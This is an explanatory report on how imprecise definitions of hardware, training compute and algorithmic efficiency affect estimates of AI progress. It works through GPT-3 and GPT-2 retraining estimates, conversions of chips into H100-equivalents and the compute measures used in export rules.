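# Can imprecise definitions of hardware, compute and efficiency still measure AI progress?

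## What is being measured, and why the definitions are imprecise

Accounts of progress in artificial intelligence usually rest on three quantities: how much hardware a developer has, how much computation it uses to train a model, and how efficiently it turns that computation into capability. The third has been the hardest to measure. Researchers express it as a yearly gain in training efficiency, the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, puts this factor at 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6, with results from 1 to 50 across model families. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, collected published estimates and found that their error bars together ran from about 1.1 to 300.

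Differences of this size compound, so over five years a gain of 2 times a year comes to 32 times, while 6 times a year comes to almost 7,800. The disagreement is partly due to thin data, but it may also arise because the quantity has no single exact definition. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay on what it would take to rebuild an older large language model (LLM), calls the concepts involved "inherently fuzzy, but nevertheless useful". Both claims need checking, and the fuzziness begins with the smallest unit.

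### Operations, chips and training runs

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and it describes how fast a chip works. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

A FLOP is not a uniform unit. Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as 8 or 16 bits. A chip can process and move 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit numbers, but with less precision, so a count of operations gives limited information about the work involved unless it specifies the format. Researchers also count operations differently. Much of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on AI hardware, points out that some researchers count that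 step as one FLOP and others as two. Their totals for the same training run can therefore differ by a factor of two.

Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed, which assumes a perfectly balanced workload. Real training runs fall well short of it, mainly because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A run's model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that it turns into useful model computation. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

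Outsiders often have to reconstruct training compute from these pieces. Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, an image-generating model. Its developer reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, that is, the equivalent of 2,500 days of work by one NVIDIA V100 chip. The calculation is:

2,500 chip-days × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 utilization × 86,400 seconds per day = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

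Two of the inputs are assumptions. The developer did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and used the V100's peak speed for that format. The utilization of 0.3 is also a guess. A utilization of 0.5, still within the typical range, would raise the total to about 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

Even with a complete log of operations, researchers would still have to decide where a training run begins and ends. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT and needed 3 percent of its training compute. Counting only the small model, as is usual, gives a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute. But the small model could not exist without the larger one, and counting both brings the total to 103 percent, slightly more than training BERT alone.

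### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute is an input, so comparing what two developers achieved with it requires a measure of performance. For language models, the measure closest to the training process is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text or code that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two carry the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026),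 describes training as building a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor of a very large body of data.

Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to solve science problems or act as an assistant, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss also depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises this as a difficulty for comparisons between developers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model fewer but harder predictions, so the average loss per token can rise even though the model has not become worse.

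For a given training method, loss falls in a fairly regular way as training compute grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern, and a common form is:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is loss, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which the formula assumes no amount of compute can remove, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Returns to compute diminish steeply. If α were 0.1, halving the gap between *L* and *E* would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much compute.

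The formula also provides a way to express efficiency. Suppose a better training method reaches any given loss with one third of the FLOP. It has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, and the new method behaves as the old one would with 3*C* in place of *C*. Researchers call that product effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives an example in which Model A uses twice as many FLOP as Model B, and A's method needs half as many FLOP as B's to reach the same performance threshold. Model A then has four times the effective compute of Model B, meaning that B's developer would need four times as many FLOP as it originally used to match A without changing its method.

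The gain is always measured relative to an older method, called the reference algorithm. The identity also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which is not true of scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Distillation fits the identity poorly for a different reason. Epoch AI observes that it reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let a developer with the same budget reach a higher level than before.

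Because effective compute is a product, researchers usually plot its growth on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition and each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, covers the same distance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude. An efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times a year adds between 0.30 and 0.78, so effective compute would grow by 1.0 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 10 to 30 times. The scale also has an empirical basis, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase therefore adds roughly the same improvement, whatever the starting point. The drawback is that a logarithmic chart makes a factor of two look minor,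 even when it means someone's costs have doubled.

### Definitional uncertainty and measurement error

The efficiency gain is less precisely defined than the other quantities, because "the same performance" can mean many things. If a developer adds artificially generated training data that consist mostly of computer code, the compute saving will probably be larger on HumanEval, a programming test, than on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and both results are correct. The gain also depends on the level of performance chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces an analysis of image classifiers in which the time for required compute to halve varies by up to a factor of ten depending on the performance threshold. GPT-3, a text model from 2020, will not learn to interpret images however much compute its developer adds, so the efficiency gain of later models on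 that task would be infinite.

The direction of comparison is a subtler choice. One can ask how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate the two questions, which have the same numerical answer only if the gain is the same at every scale.

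Metrology, the science of measurement, calls this problem definitional uncertainty. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, third edition, 2008, reissued with minor corrections in 2012) defines it as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the "finite amount of detail in the definition" of the thing being measured. It treats definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. Better instruments cannot lower this minimum. A more detailed definition can, but it also changes what people are measuring.

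JCGM's *2.16 measurement error* defines measurement error as the difference between a recorded value and a reference value. The error is known if the reference is an agreed standard, but unknown if it is the true value, as with ImageGPT's training compute. The idea works best when there is only one true value. JCGM's *2.11 true quantity value* describes an approach in which an incomplete definition leaves a set of true values, all consistent with the wording, so two estimates can differ and both be right. The true value can be treated as essentially unique only when definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other sources of uncertainty.

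A single product shows the difference. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, lists these specifications for two versions:

| Specification | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 64-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 34 | 26 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit, with sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,513 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, with sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | 3,958 | 3,026 |
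| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 2 |

Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, and the ordinary peak speed is half the listed figure. For the SXM version, using 16-bit numbers without sparsity, the peak is unambiguously 989 trillion FLOP/s. But that doesn't settle how much hardware one chip represents. One SXM chip equals about 1.3 PCIe chips by peak speed and about 1.7 by memory bandwidth, which often limits real workloads. No laboratory test can decide which ratio to use, because the choice depends on what the buyer wants the chip to do. The problem grows when the comparison spans several generations of chips.

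If every developer published complete logs of every training run, researchers would no longer have to guess ImageGPT's utilization or number format, but they would still have to choose between HumanEval and MMLU, set a passing score and decide how to treat distillation. It is not obvious whether missing data or these choices add more uncertainty to the published efficiency estimates. Epoch AI attributes most of the uncertainty to a shortage of good data, made worse by questionable statistical assumptions, and complete logs would help with both. The image-classifier analysis suggests that the choice of threshold alone can create a comparable amount of uncertainty.

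### Three tests for an imprecise measure

Whether a measure is good enough depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Three tests, devised for this report, apply to each of the cases that follow: whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable definitions, whether the signal is large relative to the error, and whether the intended use needs a level, a trend or a yes-or-no threshold.

Some conclusions hold even when definitions are imprecise. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that GPT-5 is more efficient. Choosing a different benchmark from that range would not reverse the order, provided that compute is counted over the same stages for both models. A claim that GPT-5 is a specific number of times more efficient would depend far more on the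 definitions.

A crude measure can be adequate when the trend it tracks is large enough. *Transformative AI and Compute* plays down the counting problems it lists because, on the trend it cites, training compute was doubling every six months. At that pace, counting a multiply-add as two operations instead of one changes the total by as much as half a year of growth. That hardly affects a comparison across a decade, but it could obscure the difference between two models released within a few months of each other. The essay adds that the same problems mattered in work on small embedded devices, where the error had to stay well below an order of magnitude.

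In metrology, JCGM's *2.34 target measurement uncertainty* is an upper limit on uncertainty that people choose according to how they will use the result. A company budgeting for a training run needs the actual number of chips and days. A forecaster needs a trend, and can tolerate a count that is wrong by the same factor every year. A regulator often needs to know whether a limit has been exceeded, and a modest error can change the answer. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* recommends effective compute for forecasting but advises against making it a central concept in regulation for now. Even with ordinary training compute, an error can change whether a model exceeds a limit. In the ImageGPT calculation, the model would be within a hypothetical limit of 10²² FLOP at a utilization of 0.3 and over it at 0.5.

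## What it would take to train GPT-3 again

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and outsiders know more about that training run than about the company's later ones. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 January 2024, gives central estimates that OpenAI would by then need 414 times less hardware and 170 times less compute to train an equally good model.

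If the estimates were right, gains in efficiency had contributed about as much to effective compute as growth in resources. The author used them to argue against a view common in policy circles, that AI developers were "just training bigger Transformers on more data". (The Transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models.) The figures describe the chips and methods of early 2024, so they are now out of date, but the author explained the choices behind them in enough detail for a reader to change one and recalculate the estimates.

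### Six factors and two ways to divide them

Suppose one developer's model outperforms another's across a wide range of tests. The author listed six factors that could explain the gap. Each counts either as a resource or as an efficiency gain, and one of them changes category depending on how the resource is defined:

| Factor | Example of a difference | If the resource is compute | If the resource is hardware |
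|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 25,000 chips against 10,000 | Resource | Resource |
| Chip performance | H100s against older A100s | Resource | Resource |
| Training duration | 100 days against 30 | Resource | Resource |
| Hardware efficiency | 40% utilization against 30% | Resource | Efficiency |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A better balance of model size and data | Efficiency | Efficiency |
| Data quality | Curated text against a random web scrape | Efficiency | Efficiency |

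The quantity of training data is missing from the list because the first five factors determine it. Written as a formula, the scheme is:

effective compute = *N* × *P* × *T* × *U* × *G* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each, *T* the training time and *U* the utilization. *G* and *D* are the gains from better algorithms and better data, relative to some older method. The more common way to group these factors is (*N* × *P* × *T* × *U*) × (*G* × *D*), which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. The alternative is (*N* × *P* × *T*) × (*U* × *G* × *D*), which is hardware multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. The groupings differ only in where they put *U*, so both give the same effective compute.

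A training run's hardware requirement and its compute can diverge because of low utilization or a change in number format. A chip waiting for data from memory performs no operations, so low utilization increases the hardware requirement without increasing the FLOP count. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to 8-bit might finish the same number of operations in half the time, which would halve the hardware requirement without changing the compute.

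The author considered neither division more correct. Compute is the usual choice, but in early 2024 chips accounted for most of the cost of pretraining and were scarce because the manufacturer TSMC could not package enough of them. A developer with a fixed budget or a fixed allocation of chips would therefore care more about hardware.

### Converting the 2020 run into newer chips

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study of energy use, reports that the original run used 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days. The chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each, for a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The V100's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, so utilization was just under 20 percent, well below the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical.

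These numbers do not all have the same standing. Patterson and colleagues state that OpenAI measured the chips' speed and power, the total number of operations and the data center's energy overhead. The number of chips and the number of days are not on that list, and the 14.8 days may be the result of a division. Fortunately the essay needs only their product, which follows from the measured quantities:

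3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 148,000 chip-days

If OpenAI had really used 5,000 chips for about 30 days, the amount of hardware would be the same.

Expressing this in newer chips requires an equivalence function, and the one used here is the simplest available, the ratio of peak 16-bit speeds. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, so one H100-hour counts as 7.9 V100-hours, and 10,000 V100s become about 1,264 H100s. The ratio leaves out differences in networking between chips, which this scheme includes in the hardware-efficiency factor. A rule using memory or price would give a different count. Under the speed ratio, training GPT-3 is equivalent to running 1,264 H100s for the same 14.8 days, or 355 hours. Dividing that time by 414 gives 51 minutes.

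The compute estimate can be checked against the hardware estimate. A 170-fold reduction in compute leaves 1.85 × 10²¹ FLOP. To perform that many operations in 51 minutes, 1,264 H100s would have to run at about 48 percent of their peak speed, which was demanding but achievable for good engineering teams at the time.

### Where the savings were supposed to come from

The author had no actual retraining of GPT-3 to measure, and doubted that anyone would perform one and publish it, since there was no longer a market for such a model. The totals instead combine six separate estimates:

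| Source of saving | Median gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Transformer design | 2.5 | 1.25 to 6 (80%) |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 (90%) |
| Unpublished methods | 3.5 | 1.5 to 13 (80%) |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 (80%) |
| Data quality | 2.2 | 1 to 6 (80%) |
| Hardware efficiency | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.3 (80%) |

The percentages are the probability the author assigned to the true value lying within the range.

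By 2024 most developers had adopted a revised Transformer, with changes to its internal layers and training procedure. In an experiment by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, the revised design reached the same loss as the original with about one sixth of the compute. But GPT-3 used roughly 1,600 times as much compute as their largest runs, and gains of this kind often shrink as models grow, so the author lowered the estimated saving to a factor of 2.5. The author reasoned similarly about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few. This lets them hold more parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) for the same number of operations. Papers had reported savings of 4 to 7 times, but there was some evidence that the benefit declined with scale.

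The threefold gain from balancing model size and data has a firmer basis. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, implied that this was far too little text for so large a model. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which makes the comparison easy:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
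- A smaller model with more data: 6 × 30 billion × 610 billion = 1.10 × 10²³ FLOP

The smaller model comes from Databricks' *GPT-3 quality for 500k*, a 2022 analysis by MosaicML, which Databricks later bought. MosaicML put the cost of the run at under $500,000. The "quality" in the title is the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts, so the match with GPT-3 was a forecast, not a test result. The forecast was reasonable, since according to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, a 30-billion-parameter model that MosaicML released in 2023 exceeded GPT-3's quality, though its design included other improvements.

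Some people would not call this an algorithmic gain, because the new recipe mostly consists of using more text. Commenters on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argued about this. One objected that DeepMind had simply scaled up the data, and another replied that knowing they needed to was the progress. The label doesn't affect the 170-fold estimate, which groups algorithms and data together, but it matters a great deal under a stricter definition discussed below.

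For data quality, the author relied on two small experiments. In one, a model did better than a rival after training on about 3.5 times fewer tokens, because its developer had selected web pages for their educational value. In the other, strict filtering and removal of duplicates appeared to save a factor of about 3. The author excluded savings that depend on a better model, because a developer at the frontier has none to learn from. This ruled out training a GPT-3-level model on text written by GPT-4, which would be very cheap. The web-page experiment was a borderline case, since its developer had used GPT-4 to label 100,000 examples. The author allowed it after calculating that human annotators could have done the labeling for about €25,000.

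Hardware efficiency is easier to verify. Google reached 46 percent utilization with PaLM, a large model from 2022, and MosaicML reached 40 percent on 512 H100s. A 2.5-fold gain on GPT-3's 19.6 percent would be 49 percent, near the middle of the 40 to 60 percent range Databricks gives for training MPT-type models. Switching to 8-bit numbers offered a further gain, but the fastest software for one of the Transformer's main operations did not yet support them, so developers had to choose between that software and 8-bit numbers.

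The largest multiplier, 3.5 for unpublished methods, has the weakest support. OpenAI had disclosed little about its techniques since GPT-3, so the author had to infer them from outside evidence. Google's Gemini Ultra was thought to have used 4 to 5 times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing better on language tasks, and OpenAI had cut its price by a factor of 2.5 between GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. Neither is strong evidence, because Google may have used much of that compute on images and other material that did little for language, as the author acknowledged, and companies cut prices for many reasons.

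Leaving this component out reduces the compute saving from 170 times to about 49 times, or from 3.6 times a year to 2.6. The lower rate is close to the 2.3 times a year that the author took from Epoch AI's model of the time. Much of the disagreement between the two estimates therefore depends on whether the question is what OpenAI could do or what anyone could do with published methods.

### Checking the totals

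To combine the components, the author drew a random value from each of the six distributions, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. The author raised any draw below 1 to 1, assuming that OpenAI would not adopt a change that made training worse. The median total was 414 for hardware and 170 for compute, which excludes the hardware-efficiency component.

Multiplying the gains assumes that they are independent, but a change to one part of a network may save less once another part has changed. The author tried to allow for this by putting the improvements in a fixed order and estimating each as if the earlier ones were already in place. These estimates are only as reliable as the author's judgment of how the methods interact, and the essay makes clear that the author was not a machine-learning practitioner.

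The reported total of 414 does not quite match its components. The six printed medians multiply to 361, but the printed ranges imply somewhat higher medians for three of them, which would raise the product to about 555. The yearly rate is also slightly wrong. It is given as 4.3 times a year, but the fourth root of 414 is 4.5. A slightly longer period cannot explain the difference, because the matching rate for compute, 3.6 times a year, is correct for 170 over four years.

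The uncertainty in the inputs matters much more than any of this. The author put a 27 percent probability on a total above 1,000. Combining the stated ranges gives an 80 percent interval of very roughly 70 to 2,500 for the hardware saving, or 2.9 to 7.1 times a year. Taking the fourth root makes the yearly rate look much more certain than the total. The interval also depends on the author's guesses about each component. The author was uneasy that all six medians fell between 2.2 and 3.5, which might have been a coincidence or a sign of excessive caution.

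Even if the historical rate was right, the same sources might not sustain it. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so a developer at 48 percent can gain at most another factor of 2.1. A developer can correct the balance of model size and data only once. The author recognized both limits but still expected yearly gains to grow, because much work remained on data quality and AI models would soon contribute to the research. When a commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* raised the point about one-time gains, someone replied that every algorithmic improvement is a one-time gain. The trend continues only if researchers keep finding new ones.

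### Why the author kept a measure with these faults

All of these calculations depend on what counts as a GPT-3-level model, a notion the author admitted was "not very rigorous". It meant a model that, after pretraining only, scores about as well as GPT-3 on a broad set of tests and that users would prefer to GPT-3 about half the time. Two models could both meet that description and still differ widely in particular subjects.

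The author therefore conceded that the saving depends on the test, as it does with HumanEval and MMLU. Averaging many tests solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to choose a pass mark, such as 50 or 90 percent. New abilities are a bigger problem. GPT-3 cannot interpret images, which implies an infinite gain, a result the author dismissed as silly. One solution is to exclude such changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from 2026, puts the ability to handle images, along with some kinds of reinforcement learning, in a separate group of changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. This keeps the measured gain finite but leaves out some of the most important progress.

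The 2024 essay recommended effective compute for forecasting but, because of these problems, advised against relying on it in regulation. If the resources needed for some broad level of ability fall a hundredfold, capable open models may soon spread widely, and forecasters may need to expect more powerful systems sooner. That would still be true if a different set of tests had shown a 50-fold or 200-fold fall. But a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is over the limit, and its developer could fairly object that another test would have put it under.

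The author did conclude from the estimate that governments might have to revise compute thresholds every year or two. This is consistent with the warning, since the estimate would only guide how often to revise a limit and would not determine which models exceed it.

Such a figure is also limited as a prediction, because it measures how quickly the cost of a fixed result has been falling while researchers had access to more and better chips every year, not how quickly it would have fallen without those chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that many people overlook this when they discuss restrictions on computing. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments. Another commenter gave the example of DeepMind, which tried something like 17 configurations of its Go-playing program AlphaGo before one worked. The 2024 essay includes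 a similar disclaimer that the efficiency gains might never have occurred without the growth in compute.

### A definition that leaves little progress to measure

The most serious challenge came in a comment under *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*. The commenter proposed a precise procedure:

1. Choose a target loss, and fix one enormous body of text from which any run may draw as much as it likes.
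2. For a given type of model, adjust everything that can be adjusted, including its size, its shape and the amount of text, until it reaches the target with as few FLOP as possible.
3. Repeat this for several targets, and plot the minimum compute against loss.
4. Do the same for another type of model, and divide one curve by the other at each loss.

The result is a compute-equivalent gain that is valid over the range of losses tested. It removes most of the imprecision, because it doesn't depend on a debatable pass mark on an exam and neither method is held back by a poor choice of model size.

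The commenter thought there had been very little progress by this measure. Gu and Dao's experiment suggested about a sixfold gain since GPT-3, or 1.6 times a year, plus a gain from mixture-of-experts models that nobody had measured properly. Most of the apparent historical progress had other causes. Earlier researchers had limited data and stopped training once improvement seemed to stall, so later gains partly reflected a greater willingness and ability to run large experiments.

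The author agreed that the procedure would be more systematic but pointed out that it could not detect improvements in data, because it fixes the text in advance. The commenter accepted this and did not claim that data was unimportant. The right data can achieve a lot, as shown by chess and Go models that can match good human players with only 50 million parameters. But the commenter thought that better data was a better source, and that an algorithm should be judged by how well it captures a given source. The commenter also doubted that anyone yet knew how to generate better data for language models at scale.

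The two were mostly disagreeing about what to count. The essay's own medians make this visible if the components are removed one at a time:

| What counts as an efficiency gain | Total over four years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | 361 | 4.4 |
| Without hardware efficiency | 144 | 3.5 |
| Also without data quality | 66 | 2.8 |
| Also without the balance of model size and data | 22 | 2.2 |
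| Also without unpublished methods | 6.3 | 1.6 |

The third and fourth rows follow from the commenter's definition, which holds the data fixed and gives the older method its best possible balance too. The last row limits the comparison to published designs. Its result is close to the commenter's figure, partly by coincidence, since the author had discounted Gu and Dao's result and added a gain for mixture of experts. The yearly rate fell from 4.4 in the first row to 1.6 in the last, although no measurement changed.

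This weakens the essay's main claim, that efficiency mattered as much as resources. By the essay's figures, OpenAI used about 68 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude. If efficiency improved 170 times, or 2.2 orders, the two contributions look similar. If it improved only sixfold, or 0.8 orders, resources would have contributed more than twice as much. The claim therefore depends on a broad definition of efficiency. Every row of the table supports the more modest claim that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by more than a third each year, since this is true even when efficiency improves by 1.6 times a year.

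Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether researchers have found fundamentally better learning methods should prefer the commenter's. A forecaster who wants to know how cheaply somebody could train a GPT-3-level model has no reason to exclude better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most of the gains that people call algorithmic, so the exclusion may also be a large one.

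### A real retraining, of GPT-2

Developers have since retrained GPT-3's smaller predecessor, GPT-2, which allows a comparison between two actual runs (Willison, 2026). In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. By January 2026 an open project called nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 each year.

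That figure reflects both cheaper chips and better training. The 2024 essay's equivalence function can separate them. Patterson and colleagues list a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v3, so the original run took the equivalent of about 669 H100-hours, against 24 for nanochat. The hardware requirement fell by a factor of about 27, or 1.6 a year, and the lower price of peak speed accounts for the remaining factor of about 21. But Google also rented out TPU v3s in boards of four chips. If the 32 units were boards, the hardware requirement fell by a factor of about 110, or 2 a year, while the saving in dollars stays the same.

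Both rates are well below the essay's 4.5. The comparison tests that figure only indirectly, because GPT-2 was far smaller than GPT-3 and some savings, including those from balancing model size and data, grow with scale. Nanochat also could not include OpenAI's unpublished methods, which supplied the largest multiplier in the 2024 estimate.

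## Counting different chips in one unit

Converting GPT-3's V100s into H100s by peak speed took a single division, because OpenAI used only one kind of chip. Estimating the computing capacity of a company, or of the whole world, is harder because Google, Amazon, NVIDIA and others have produced dozens of different AI chips and keep replacing them. Analysts usually convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match them on a chosen property, such as total peak speed.

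Converting chips to H100-equivalents can change how fast the total seems to grow. Broadcom, which supplies Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that these chips equaled 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. The converted total grew faster than the number of chips because Google was switching to more powerful TPUs, which raised the average from about 2.1 H100-equivalents per chip to 2.5.

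### Conversion by peak speed

Epoch AI compares chips by their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 4,614 trillion for Google's TPU v7, so one TPU v7 is 2.3 H100-equivalents. An older chip usually counts as less than one H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's sales table, the 215,200 A100s that NVIDIA sold in the third quarter of 2022 count as 67,855 H100-equivalents, or 0.32 each.

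The H100 is an arbitrary unit. If Epoch AI used the A100 instead, every total would be about 3.2 times as large, and every growth rate would stay the same. The choice of number format matters more. NVIDIA's GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed as its predecessor, the GB200, but is much faster with 4-bit numbers. The two therefore count equally under the 8-bit rule, while one GB300 would count as about 1.5 GB200s under a rule that included 4-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that GB300s accounted for about half of all spending on the chips it tracked in the last quarter of 2025, so the choice of rule affects the total.

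The number of chips is also uncertain, because Google does not disclose it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* infers it from Broadcom's revenue. In 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors. Roughly 65 percent of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for about 90 percent of the custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion. The *Methodology* estimates what each TPU costs to make, adds Broadcom's profit margin to get a price, and divides Google's spending by the average price of the TPUs in production.

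Any of these steps can introduce measurement errors, which are separate from differences of definition. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same money. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then disclosed about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a bug that made its prices for NVIDIA chips too high and therefore its counts of them too low.

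Converting to H100-equivalents removes some of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which chips Google bought. If Google spent $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's median prices, it could have bought 100,000 TPU v7s or 293,000 of the cheaper TPU v6e. Those purchases would equal 233,000 and 271,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The chip counts differ by a factor of 2.9, but the H100-equivalents differ by only 16 percent because the two models offer similar 8-bit speed per dollar.

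### The H100 and the H20

NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market as a heavily downgraded version of the H100, and began shipping it in February 2024. NVIDIA reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory speed. According to published specifications, the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100 SXM. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

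An H20's value in H100-equivalents therefore depends heavily on the rule. The table compares it with a TPU v7, which has a memory bandwidth of 7.37 terabytes per second:

| Equivalence function | One H20, in H100s | One TPU v7, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Price | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The prices are Epoch AI's central estimates, with each chip compared to an H100 in the same year (2024 for the H20, 2025 for the TPU). Analysts thought NVIDIA shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. By that estimate, its Chinese customers received the equivalent of 150,000, 430,000 or 1.2 million H100s, depending on the rule.

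The H20 and the TPU v7 have nearly the same price, although the TPU is about 16 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. A chip's price partly reflects its value to the buyer, but it also depends on the seller's margin and the buyer's alternatives. Google designs its own TPUs and pays Broadcom's margin on top of the production cost, whereas NVIDIA's customers pay NVIDIA's higher margin. Chinese buyers in 2024 could not legally import a better NVIDIA chip.

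Speed and bandwidth matter to different degrees in different tasks. Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, so that the whole model occupies 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations, two per parameter. At peak speeds, the times are:

| Step | H100 SXM | H20 |
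|---|---|---|
| Read the model from memory once | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. For a single user, reading memory is slower, and the H20 generates text about 19 percent faster because it reads memory faster. But a chip can process the tokens of a long prompt together, using each parameter many times after reading it. Arithmetic then takes most of the time, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Serving many users at once has a similar effect, and on these figures the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Training also processes many tokens together, so the H100 is generally faster for that too. A real system would have a different crossover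 point, partly because it must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, which helps the H20.

### Export limits based on arithmetic

US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-add steps per second × bit length

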